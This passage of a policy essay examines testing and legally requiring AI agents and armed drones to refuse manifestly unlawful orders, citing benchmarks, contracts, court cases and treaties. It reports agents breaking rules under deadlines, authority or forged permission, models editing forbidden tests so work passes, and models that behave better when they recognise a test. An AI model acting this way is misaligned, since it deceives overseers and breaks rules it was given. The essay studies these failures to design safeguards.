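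Of about twenty models, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o did best, answering 95.4 per cent of the questions correctly, and Mistral 7B did worst, at 81.1 per cent. Most models refused no questions, and the highest refusal rate was 1.7 per cent, or nine questions. Words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" appeared to trigger some of the refusals.

Such low rates of wrongful refusal are encouraging, but reviewers had checked the questions to keep violence out of them, and real orders to use force are violent. A high score also does not show that a model will refuse anything, because a model may know that soldiers must not shoot prisoners and still help plan the shooting. Even the stronger models did worse on questions about the treatment of detainees, where many manifestly unlawful orders arise. Johns and colleagues accept that a high score is not evidence of readiness for autonomous use.

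Some military developers regard refusals as a defect, and *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) argues for reducing them to zero. A model built to that standard could have a perfect refusal score on ARMOR 2025 and still obey an order to fire on the sit-in, so the city has to include unlawful orders in its own test.

A harder kind of test gives the model a military problem and checks whether its plan is legal. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 136 scenarios adapted from real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. Some involve human shields or a military target next to a protected building. Of the nine models tested, the leading commercial ones mostly kept to the law, but models small enough to run on field hardware broke it in nearly 70 per cent of cases. Many of these cases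 involved judgements of proportionality, which lawyers also dispute, so the figure does not measure how often the small models would agree to a manifestly unlawful order, such as an order to commit a massacre.

Li and colleagues also found that having a model write out its reasoning before it recommended anything reduced the violations. Performance fell sharply when they withheld information or compressed the models to four bits per number, a common way of fitting a model onto a small computer. The city should therefore test the exact version that will run on the drones, because a supplier's results for the full-sized model in a data centre could be much better.

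### From answering to acting

A chat model has nothing left to do after it declines a question, but an agent that refuses leaves its task unfinished. The agent may also reach an illegal act through several steps that each look harmless, and because it has tools, a bad decision can take effect before anyone reads it.

In *SCRAPEBENCH*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) measured how agents handle a minor legal rule. They told six agents to scrape (automatically copy) the front pages of 1,895 popular websites. Of these, 1,626 prohibited scraping, either in their terms of service or in robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs which pages to leave alone. An agent complied if it did not scrape a site that prohibited scraping. Declining to scrape any of the other 269 sites counted as a wrongful refusal.

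When given only the task, five of the six agents almost never complied, and the sixth, Grok, complied 11 per cent of the time. They did little better after looking up the rules. When the researchers supplied links to the rules, GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt every time and the terms of service 83 per cent of the time, but complied in only 14 per cent of cases. In a sample of violations for which agents gave a reason, about 70 per cent of the time they said that robots.txt allowed scraping and disregarded the terms of service. Pasting the full text of both documents into the instruction raised compliance above 70 per cent for the GPT, Claude and Gemini agents.

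The researchers also had 180 people decide whether to press a button that would scrape a site. The two rates have to be read together:

| Who decided, and under what instruction | Left prohibiting sites alone | Left permitting sites alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, rules pasted in | 83.6% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, told to ignore the rules | 99.7% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, rules pasted in | 75.2% | 1.5% |
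| Gemini 3.1 Pro, told to ignore the rules | 41.6% | 27.7% |
| People, no mention of the rules | 48.9% | 38.9% |
| People, strong legal warning | 65.1% | 45.8% |

When told to ignore the law, Claude refused almost everything, possibly because the wording of the instruction set off its safety training. This makes it look most law-abiding under that instruction if only the first column is considered. People were far more cautious than the agents under a neutral instruction, but they hardly distinguished between the two kinds of site. The comparison is loose because people had only to press a button, which is easier than the agents' task.

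Scraping a website against its terms is far from a manifest crime, and an agent that does it may still refuse to put an opposition leader on an arrest list. The more useful finding for the city is that an agent can read a rule and then break it, so a test has to record what the agent does as well as whether it can state the law.

### Deadlines, managers and forged permission

An unlawful order will usually come from someone who has authority over the enforcer and is often in a hurry. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) studied these pressures in an office setting. Twelve language models each played a purchasing assistant that had to buy toner cartridges. The assistant's instructions mentioned an environmental regulation that covered purchases over $1,000 and favoured certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified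 one $2,800.

Across different wordings of the rule and different fines, compliance ranged from 43.5 per cent for the worst model to 89.5 per cent for the best. Neither the models' scores on standard tests nor their developers' descriptions of the training predicted which would do well. Mentioning a small fine made some models less compliant. Gemini 3 Flash always complied with a firmly worded rule that mentioned no penalty, but complied only 34 per cent of the time when the researchers added a $2,400 fine and an unlikely audit. When the fine was large and an audit was likely, it again complied every time. The small fine seems to have led the model to treat the rule as one it could pay to break. An agent that selects people for arrest might treat the rule against wrongful arrest the same way if its instructions mention how much compensation the city pays for one.

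Authority had a larger effect. When the researchers worded the rule as a fact about the regulation and added a manager's note allowing any supplier, compliance fell to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine. Under a board policy of cutting costs, five models complied at most 4 per cent of the time, however large the fine.

Deadlines lowered scores the most. With the same wording and a small fine, every model scored 9 per cent or less when the request was urgent. When the researchers added an instruction to follow all applicable laws whatever the user asked, only Qwen 3.5 Flash recovered completely, and three models stayed at zero.

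Some models may have read the softer wording as leaving them a choice, so these figures probably overstate how readily they would break a clear command. Buying the wrong office toner is also far less serious than killing people. But the pressures resemble those on the square, where the commander can say that he has the minister's permission and that the minister arrives in ten minutes. A test in which every order is polite and allows plenty of time would miss the conditions in which all twelve models failed.

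In 96 per cent of some 6,700 violations, the models' explanations mentioned the regulation they were breaking, so a person reading the log could have caught most of them. Mistral Small and Qwen 3.5 Flash, which were among the most compliant models overall, had the highest share of violations with no mention of the regulation. Models often changed a non-compliant answer to a compliant one when someone asked them to double-check. Such a request is an easy safeguard to add for warrants, but it will do little good if the only person asking is the police chief who wants the arrests.

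Permission can also be false. *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) tested three models on seven software repair tasks. Each task contained a real fault and a test that no correct repair could pass. The models could make that test pass only by editing it, which their instructions forbade. In one version, a forged message, supposedly from a person in charge, gave them permission to edit the test, but the original ban still stood.

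Claude Fable 5.1 never edited a test. GPT-5.6 Sol edited a test in two of seven runs with the forged permission when it had convenient editing tools, and in none of seven when editing took more effort. Gemini 3.8 Flash edited a test in one of five runs under a different set of instructions, then undid the change on its next turn. Reports that another agent had edited a test and gone unpunished produced no edits.

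The counts are tiny, but they suggest what to vary in a police test. Testers should send the same forged permission to drones that can fire immediately and to drones that must first request an unlock. They should attribute it to the commander in some trials and to a judge in others, because the fleet will have been designed to give a judge's permission more weight.

The test should also include the human operator. Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, argue that evaluations of military targeting should cover the model together with its data, screens, operators, chain of command and pace of work. They cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to check a target from a list of 37,000. An operator who catches every criminal order in a quiet laboratory may catch few at that speed. The city should measure how often the operator stops an unlawful order that the machine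 has let through, and how often he ignores a correct warning because earlier ones were false.

### How many trials are enough

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's perfect score on 322 prompts does not show that it never fails. Suppose a machine wrongly obeys with probability p each time, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is only 5 per cent. A machine with a higher failure rate would probably have failed at least once. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

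p ≈ 3/n

For 322 trials the bound is about 0.9 per cent, so a model that wrongly answered one such prompt in 110 could still have produced the perfect score by luck. Claude Fable 5.1 made no edits in 20 runs with forged permission, but if we treat those runs as one experiment, the true rate of such edits could be as high as 14 per cent.

To show that a drone wrongly obeys fewer than one unlawful order in 10,000, the city needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials, and two failures to about 63,000. Confirming the wrongful-refusal rate of 0.001 per cent, which earlier made the fleet's refusals trustworthy, requires 300,000 lawful orders without a mistake. The city can't stage that many sit-ins with actors, but it can feed recorded or simulated footage to the drones' software. At one trial a minute, a single computer can run 30,000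 trials in about three weeks.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, which is hard to arrange. Testers who write 300 scenarios and reword each a hundred times can run 30,000 trials. But if the software fails on either every version of a scenario or none, they learn about as much as from 300 trials, and the bound is 1 per cent, not 0.01 per cent. Repeating a prompt on a system that always gives the same answer adds no information.

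The trials also have to resemble the orders the drones will receive, and a commander chooses his words deliberately. If each new wording of an unlawful order has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, a commander who tries 100 of them has a 63 per cent chance of success. If the chance for each wording is one in 10,000, his chance of success falls to 1 per cent. The city should therefore also pay testers to try to get an unlawful order past the drones by any means they can think of. The city can't estimate a failure rate from their results, because they are searching for the worst case, but a single success reveals a fault that random trials might miss.

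Every change to the software puts these test results in doubt, which is a reason to change the vision software rarely and to show new results to the people who sign for a change before they sign.

### Models that recognise a test

More trials don't help if the machine behaves differently when tested. Hernandez Delgado calls this "performative compliance", in which an agent learns to look law-abiding during evaluation and does harm once oversight weakens. The argument relies on experiments in which capable models changed their behaviour when they thought they were being evaluated. This evidence shows that the problem is possible, but not how common it would be in an enforcer.

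If an arrest agent wrongly obeys 5 per cent of unlawful orders in service, recognises 90 per cent of tests, and never fails a test it recognises, its measured failure rate will be 0.5 per cent, a tenth of the real one. Even thirty thousand trials would not correct this error, because a larger sample only makes the estimate more precise.

A written rule like the city's has little room to behave differently in a test than in deployment, since it gives the same result from the same evidence. Its vision software can still do better on clean test footage than on a smoky square at dusk, so the test footage should be as poor as real footage. The danger is greater with a language model, which may detect that a scenario is a test because it is too neat or because the parties have names like "Nation A".

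One remedy is to make the tests resemble real work. Okamoto and colleagues placed their purchasing agent in an ordinary office chat for this reason, although five suppliers who differ neatly in price and certification may still look contrived. A police force could take a real day's orders from its records, change one so that it requires a crime, and replay the whole day. After deployment, it could keep testing the arrest agent by adding invented warrants to its normal workload, with a clerk whom the agent cannot influence stopping them before anyone acts on them. Hernandez Delgado similarly proposes monitoring after release, along with a benchmark to detect changes in legal behaviour between contexts.

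Comparing results from different tests is useful even when no single test is perfect. If the agent refuses 99.9 per cent of criminal orders in an obvious laboratory test but 95 per cent in a disguised one, the difference suggests that its behaviour depends on the setting. Matching rates are only mildly reassuring, because the agent may have recognised both as tests.

A model might also make the opposite mistake and carry out an order it would otherwise refuse, because it believes it is in a simulation where nobody would get hurt. The commander could exploit this by announcing over the command channel that the operation is an exercise and the people on the square are actors, so the testers should include that lie. The drones should refuse to fire in an exercise exactly as they would in reality. If the police want to practise shooting, they can unload the drones' guns first.

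### From one drone to a fleet

The failure rate of one drone is not enough to predict how a hundred will behave together. Suppose each drone has a 10 per cent chance of refusing the order to fire on the square. On average ten will refuse, whether or not the drones decide independently. If they do, the chance that none refuses is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 10,000. If they are identical copies facing the same input, either all hundred refuse, with probability 0.1, or none does, with probability 0.9.

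If ten out of a hundred armed drones refuse to fire, the people on the square get little protection, because the other ninety can kill everyone there. But each of the ten sends a report of its refusal to the prosecutor. If the drones are identical copies, there is a one in ten chance that none of them fires and a nine in ten chance that they all fire, leaving no refusal to report.

Which arrangement is safer depends on how many machines the crime needs. Suppose each drone now refuses with probability 0.95, so that about five in a hundred obey. The chance that enough of them obey is then:

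| Drones needed for the crime | Independent drones | Identical copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99% | 5% |
| 10 | 3% | 5% |
| 50 | Practically 0% | 5% |

One drone can massacre a crowd, so a hundred drones that decide independently whether to refuse are far more dangerous than a hundred copies that all decide alike, because at least one is more likely to obey. Independent drones are safer in a coup, because holding a capital city takes many machines and it is less likely that enough of them will obey. Human soldiers are closer to the independent case, which may be why refusals have stopped coups more often than individual shootings.

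Controllers face the same choice between independent drones and identical copies when orders are lawful. If each drone wrongly refuses one lawful order in 1,000, a commander with a hundred independent drones will have at least one refuse in about 10 per cent of operations, and he can bring a few spares to replace it. If the drones are identical copies, the whole fleet will refuse together in one operation in 1,000 on average. That operation could be a hostage rescue, and spares would not help because they run the same software.

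Identical copies also let a ruler test orders in advance, which he could never do with soldiers. He can try different orders on one drone in a hangar until it accepts one, and know that the other ninety-nine will accept it too. This removes the uncertainty about who would refuse, which restrained officials in Leipzig.

Independent judgements are much more valuable if the fleet pools them. Suppose no drone may fire once five of the hundred have refused. If each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing an unlawful order, the fleet stops about 98 per cent of the time. If each wrongly refuses one lawful order in 1,000, the fleet wrongly stops less than once in ten million lawful operations. The rule adds nothing if the drones are identical copies, since they all refuse or all obey.

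Real drones fall somewhere between these extremes. Copies of the same software read the same order, so they will tend to judge its wording alike. Their cameras view the scene from different angles, and a phone that resembles a pistol from the north may clearly be a phone from the east. Pooling should therefore work better for what the drones see than for what the commander tells them.

The city could get more independence by buying software from several suppliers, but models from different suppliers can share a weakness. In the purchasing experiment, all twelve models failed under deadline pressure, even though they came from at least eleven different developers' training processes. Zhang offers a little evidence for mixing models. Teams of three different models recognised the impossible test in 19 of 21 runs, compared with 14 of 21 for teams of three copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. With so few runs,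 the difference could be chance, and recognising a contradiction is different from refusing an order.

Testers can measure how often different suppliers' software fails together by giving every system the same unlawful orders. If two systems each wrongly obey 5 per cent of the orders, independent failures would coincide on one order in 400. If they coincide on one order in 25, the second system repeats most of the first one's mistakes, and the city pays for two suppliers but gets little more protection than one would give.

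## Putting the requirement into law and contracts

A city can thoroughly test that its drones refuse manifestly unlawful orders, but the next mayor could still replace them with a fleet that obeys such orders. Only a law, or a contract that remains in force after the people who signed it have left, can prevent that. Governments have written many rules about keeping human judgement in the use of weapons, but they have paid far less attention to machines refusing human orders.

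### What current rules require

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Lawyers must review each weapon, and its users must follow the law of war. Apart from some defensive and non-lethal types, an autonomous weapon needs the approval of three senior officials before development and again before it enters service. The deputy secretary can waive those approvals in urgent cases, but not the rule on human judgement.

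None of this obliges a weapon to refuse an order. The nearest provision requires a weapon to break off an attack or ask the operator if it cannot complete the attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. The directive aims to prevent "unintended engagements", so it would not require an army drone to refuse an order to shoot prisoners, because the commander intends those deaths. It also requires that engineers be able to reprogram a weapon quickly, which helps them correct faults but would help them remove refusals too. The directive does not cover an AI agent that selects people for arrest, since the agent is not a weapon.

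No other state appears to have published a requirement that armed machines refuse unlawful orders. A state may have a secret rule, but the public would have little reason to rely on it.

Police rules also focus on the human. In November 2022 San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police use remote-controlled robots to kill in extreme cases, with a senior officer's approval, and reversed the decision a week later. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some police uses, such as predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of them. For many other uses it will require that a person can disregard or stop the system, for example by rejecting a list of suspects it recommends. The system would not have to reject a list that an officer wants.

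In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War (2026). He told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, and to use models free of supplier policies that might limit lawful military applications. He also wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. The city's 30,000 refusal trials would take about three weeks of those 30 days.

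Hegseth's memo neither mentioned nor repealed the directive requiring human judgement, and Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the directive as a current requirement in September. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) therefore overstates the memo's effect when it says the memo "apparently removed" the requirement. But the worry has some basis, because Hegseth ordered officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with the memo and created a monthly board that can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. The rule on human judgement is only department policy, so on a plain reading the board could waive it.

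A statute would be harder to waive. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. In July, however, Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version of the bill in protest at the war with Iran, and War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* describes no progress since. Even if the provision passed, it would not help when the human in authority orders a crime.

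### A refusal test in the weapons review

A requirement to refuse could enter military practice through the legal review of new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own rules.

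Reviewers normally consider a weapon's expected use. The states that negotiated Article 36 did not want to analyse every possible misuse, because almost any weapon can be misused. A rifle passes review even though a soldier can shoot prisoners with it, and a drone that obeys unlawful orders would pass for the same reason.

A soldier with a rifle makes every legal judgement, and the soldier's training and criminal liability lie outside the Article 36 weapons review. A drone that identifies a person and fires takes over part of the soldier's work, so the review should cover how it does that part, including how it responds to an order the soldier would have had to refuse. Some government lawyers would reject this reading of Article 36, but a state can add a refusal test to its own review procedure without settling the argument.

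Reviewers would first decide which acts the machine must refuse and what rates of wrongful obedience and wrongful refusal are acceptable. An independent team would then send lawful and unlawful orders, some of them disguised, to the exact version that the armed forces plan to use. Approval would cover only that version and would lapse when anyone changed the rule or the vision software. The American directive already contains a weaker form of this condition, requiring a new senior review if an approved weapon's algorithms, missions or targets change substantially.

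Reviewers may have little time to test whether a machine refuses unlawful orders. In September 2026 Hegseth told reviewers to finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Ten days are enough for 14,400 trials at one a minute. If the machine passed all of them, and the trials were independent, reviewers could be 95 per cent confident that it wrongly obeys fewer than one in 4,800 unlawful orders. A refusal test can therefore fit within the deadline if the supplier has the software and test footage ready, but there would be no time to repair a machine that fails.

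Article 36 covers weapons of war, and governments rarely publish their reviews. A city that wants a similar check on its police would have to create one. Its council could forbid the purchase of armed drones until an independent laboratory had published its test results.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to limit how a government uses its product. Anthropic did so in its contract with the Pentagon, and the two have been in court over the consequences since March 2026.

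In July 2025, Anthropic became one of four companies to win defence contracts worth up to $200 million each. Its Claude models were already running on classified government networks. The company later asked for two exceptions, which Harris and Cho quote in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*: fully autonomous weapons, because it did not consider current models reliable enough, and mass domestic surveillance of Americans, because it regarded this as a violation of fundamental rights.

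Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the next steps, drawing on a later court opinion. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept an "all lawful uses" term. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that the company would be designated a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that officials normally reserve this label for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

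OpenAI soon signed its own agreement with the Pentagon and, according to Human Rights Watch, accepted "any lawful use". OpenAI's published red lines rule out helping with war crimes. That rule conflicts with accepting any lawful use only if government lawyers approve something that OpenAI considers a war crime.

Hegseth had based the designation on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco permanently blocked the designation under one of them, finding that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company. She called it "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). That statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers sabotage, unwanted functions and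 manipulation by "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one.

The majority's reasons matter to anyone building a machine that refuses orders. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government had shown that Claude declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms. The Pentagon feared that people would die if the model refused during active operations, and the judges in the majority found this fear reasonable even without evidence of bad intent. They also held that how Anthropic trained the model could constrain operations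 even if the company had no access to it after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had by then resolved the refusals in question. The dissenting judge thought that the second statute, like the first, required malicious intent.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the designation stands until it does. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*,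 Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### A company's limits and a machine's refusal

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave the government's position on CNBC on 20 November. He argued that because military suppliers make weapons, software they are not allowed to use for weapons development is itself a risk to supply. According to Freedom Bunker's account of the interview, he described wider restrictions than the two exceptions Anthropic names, including a ban on battlefield management.

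There are stronger arguments on his side. Voters can remove a government but not a software company, and a commander cannot negotiate with a supplier's lawyers during a battle. An army that bought models from five companies might have to follow five sets of rules.

Anthropic's best argument is about reliability, because a manufacturer knows its product's faults better than the customer does. A manufacturer that believes its model will mistake civilians for fighters has good reason not to sell it for a job where that mistake kills people. The surveillance exception depends more on values. A government may be able to watch its citizens on a huge scale without breaking any law, so a promise of "lawful use" doesn't resolve Anthropic's concern. The government can reply that legislators, not suppliers, should change the law.

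Both sides can accept that a company may decline a sale and that a government may buy elsewhere. Their lawsuits are about whether the government may also keep the company's products out of its contractors' work. Whoever wins, a supplier's terms are weak protection for the public, because the supplier can drop them under pressure and a competitor may never have had any.

A company's refusal to sell also differs from a machine's refusal to act. Anthropic's two exceptions would not have stopped the order to clear the square, because a human commander chose the targets and the order did not involve surveillance. A fully autonomous drone that never shot a harmless person would still have fallen under the first exception. Lawyers can argue about a contract term for months before delivery, whereas a built-in refusal takes effect when the order arrives, even if the supplier has since changed its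 mind or gone bankrupt.

The D.C. Circuit counted Claude's own refusals, like Anthropic's terms, as evidence of a risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* suggests that the ruling may affect other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government needs. A company that added refusals on its own initiative would therefore be taking a legal risk. It would be much safer if a statute or the government's own specification required the refusals, because it would be hard to call a required function unwanted.

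Such a specification is compatible with "any lawful use". The Pentagon's own manual calls firing on the shipwrecked clearly illegal, so a drone that refuses to do it denies the Pentagon no lawful use, unless it makes a mistake about the facts. The city could write the following into its contract for the police drones:

- the rule against firing at a person without independent evidence of a threat to life;
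- maximum rates of wrongful obedience and wrongful refusal, which an independent laboratory measures on the delivered version;
- the signatures that any change to the rule or the vision software needs;
- an automatic report of every refusal to the prosecutor;
- a promise that the city will not treat a refusal under the rule as a breach of contract or exclude the supplier because of it.

The promise not to punish the supplier copies the protection that the UN's Basic Principles give to police officers who refuse to use unlawful force. But a mayor and an obliging supplier could easily agree to delete all these clauses. A statute should require these clauses and let someone outside the contract, such as the prosecutor or a resident, enforce them in court.

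### The November 2026 conference

International law might eventually require the same of every state. The main forum for rules on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, whose Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the parties gave a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be binding. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which the UN secretary-general had wanted them to conclude by the end of the year.

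Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so one objection is enough to block a decision. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and noted that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN committee vote a month earlier. It wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people.

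Neither account of the outcome mentions a duty on machines to refuse orders. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes the experts' 2026 report as dealing with human control before and during deployment and giving no responsibility to the companies that build the weapons. A future instrument could include refusal as a design rule, but states that reject any binding rules are unlikely to accept it. The convention also does not apply to riots and similar disturbances, so whatever the experts draft will not cover the drones above the square.

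### Duties for government agents

O'Keefe and colleagues instead propose national legislation that would place legal duties directly on AI agents without giving them any rights. This would close the gap in their prison example, where the statute did not cover the agent. They would require agents in high-stakes government work to follow the law.

To enforce the requirement, courts could hold developers and users liable after an agent does harm. Regulators could demand proof that an agent follows the law before anyone deploys it. The law could also deny legal effect to what a lawless agent does, much as courts exclude evidence that the police obtained illegally.

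Liability after the event is the weakest of these options against a government, because immunity often protects the officials in charge and taxpayers pay the damages. Denying legal effect works for official documents. If the police use an unapproved agent to issue warrants, a judge can declare the warrants void and release everyone the agent selected. Releasing the guilty among them is a real drawback, but the risk of losing these cases gives the police chief a reason to use an approved agent. Armed machines need approval in advance because a judge cannot undo a shooting.

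Legislators would still have to decide how much law to include. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to follow a broad body of law, which a regulator would have great difficulty certifying. Certifying that a drone follows a one-sentence rule is much easier. A legislature could begin with a short list of acts that armed machines must refuse, and extend the duty to other agents as testing improves.

### Who is liable

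If a machine carries out a criminal order, the person who gave the order is the easiest to convict. If a commander orders drones to shoot people at a sit-in, the law can treat the drones as it would a rifle and hold him responsible for the killings. The command log is evidence of his intent. An operator who knowingly passed the order on is also liable, and cannot use superior orders as a defense when the crime was obvious.

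Liability further up the chain is more complicated. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are responsible for crimes by forces under their control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This assumes that a subordinate committed a crime, which a machine cannot do. The article could therefore apply to a general who let a colonel turn drones on prisoners, but it fits much less well if the drones killed them because of a software fault.

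Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes a Russian drone with experimental AI that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a filling station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering. He argues that a commander is unlikely to face prosecution when a weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it, because international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. The problem is smaller for manifestly unlawful orders, where the commander wants the deaths, but it still gives the commander a reason to order something vague, such as "secure the area", and leave the details to the machine.

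Military suppliers have considerable protection from liability for design defects in the United States. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A supplier of drones that obey unlawful orders could use this defence if the specification never mentioned refusal. If the specification required refusal, such drones would not meet it and the defence would fail. Adding the requirement to the specification would therefore expose the supplier to liability without a new liability law.

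An engineer who removes a machine's ability to refuse manifestly unlawful orders may help to cause a massacre months later without knowing about the plan, so prosecutors would struggle to prove that the engineer was an accomplice. A legislature could make unauthorised removal an offence in itself, so that prosecutors could act before anyone dies.

If the drones wrongly refuse to shoot a gunman and a hostage dies, usually nobody has committed a crime. The commander might be negligent if he knew the fleet could not handle such a case and kept no officers ready. Otherwise the family's claim would be against the city, which could recover money from the supplier if the drones refused more often than the contract allowed.

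These payments affect how the supplier sets the refusal threshold. If it considers only its own money, it will put its own costs into the earlier formula. Suppose it must pay $10 million for a fatal wrongful refusal but, because of its legal protection, expects to pay only $1 million for wrongful obedience. Its cheapest threshold is then 10/(10 + 1), so the drones would obey unless an order were at least 91 per cent likely to be unlawful. The city wanted a threshold of 0.1 per cent for an order to fire on a crowd. To give the supplier a reason to choose that threshold, damages for wrongful obedience would have to be 999 times those for wrongful refusal, which no court would award. The city should therefore set the threshold in the specification itself and charge the supplier for wrongful refusals only above the agreed rate.

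### Why a government would bind itself

A government has selfish reasons to limit its own machines. A president who fears a coup should want drones that would refuse a mutinous general's order to fire on a crowd, and any government should want a fleet that hackers cannot turn against its citizens. The ruling party also has reason to want limits because its opponents may control the fleet after the next election.

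Suppose a party values obedient machines at 10 when it governs and at −30 when its opponents govern. If it has a 40 per cent chance of losing power, the machines' expected value to it is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30, or −6, so it should support a law requiring machines to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, whoever governs. If its chance of losing is 5 per cent, the expected value is 8, and it should keep the machines obedient. With these invented values, the party gains from the law whenever its chance of losing exceeds 25 per cent. A party that plans to cancel the next election puts that chance near zero, so a government that most needs the restraint will have no interest in adopting it. The law therefore has its best chance of passing while power still changes hands.

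A government might pass a law requiring drones to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, then ignore it. Outside inspectors would then have to check the drones themselves, which is harder than checking many older weapons. Satellites can count missile silos, but a drone that refuses unlawful orders looks the same as one that doesn't, and an engineer can replace its software in minutes. Inspectors would need a digital fingerprint of the approved software, hardware that proves which version is running and reveals tampering, and a record of updates that the government cannot edit. They would also need to pick drones at random, without warning, and test them with orders the police had never seen.

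How well random inspection works depends on how many drones the ruler has altered. If he has altered 50 out of 100, enough to help him hold the capital, inspectors who examine 10 at random will almost certainly find at least one. If he has altered only five, to kill a few opponents, the inspectors have about a 42 per cent chance of finding one, and they would have to examine 45 drones to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

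Governments will object that inspectors could learn how to hide from the vision software, knowledge that an enemy could use. Inspectors could reduce this risk by testing the software on their own footage in a sealed room and taking away only the results. Even then, governments are likely to resist foreign inspectors more than their own courts and auditors.

Domestic auditors have already looked at military AI. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once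 it was in use. The office responsible for teaching those principles had filled only three of its ten positions. These findings are useful, but they rest on officials' answers, and auditors would have to test a machine to verify that it refuses manifestly unlawful orders.

The inspectors would also need somebody to act on their findings. According to War on the Rocks, the Trump administration has disputed Congress's authority to limit its power and has refused to follow some of its directions, which leaves Congress with its control of money, its oversight powers and impeachment. Control of money may be the most practical of these for a fleet of drones. A legislature could fund the fleet one year at a time and release the next year's budget only after the inspectors had reported. Without that budget, drones already in service would keep flying for a while, but they would eventually need batteries,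 spare parts and mechanics.
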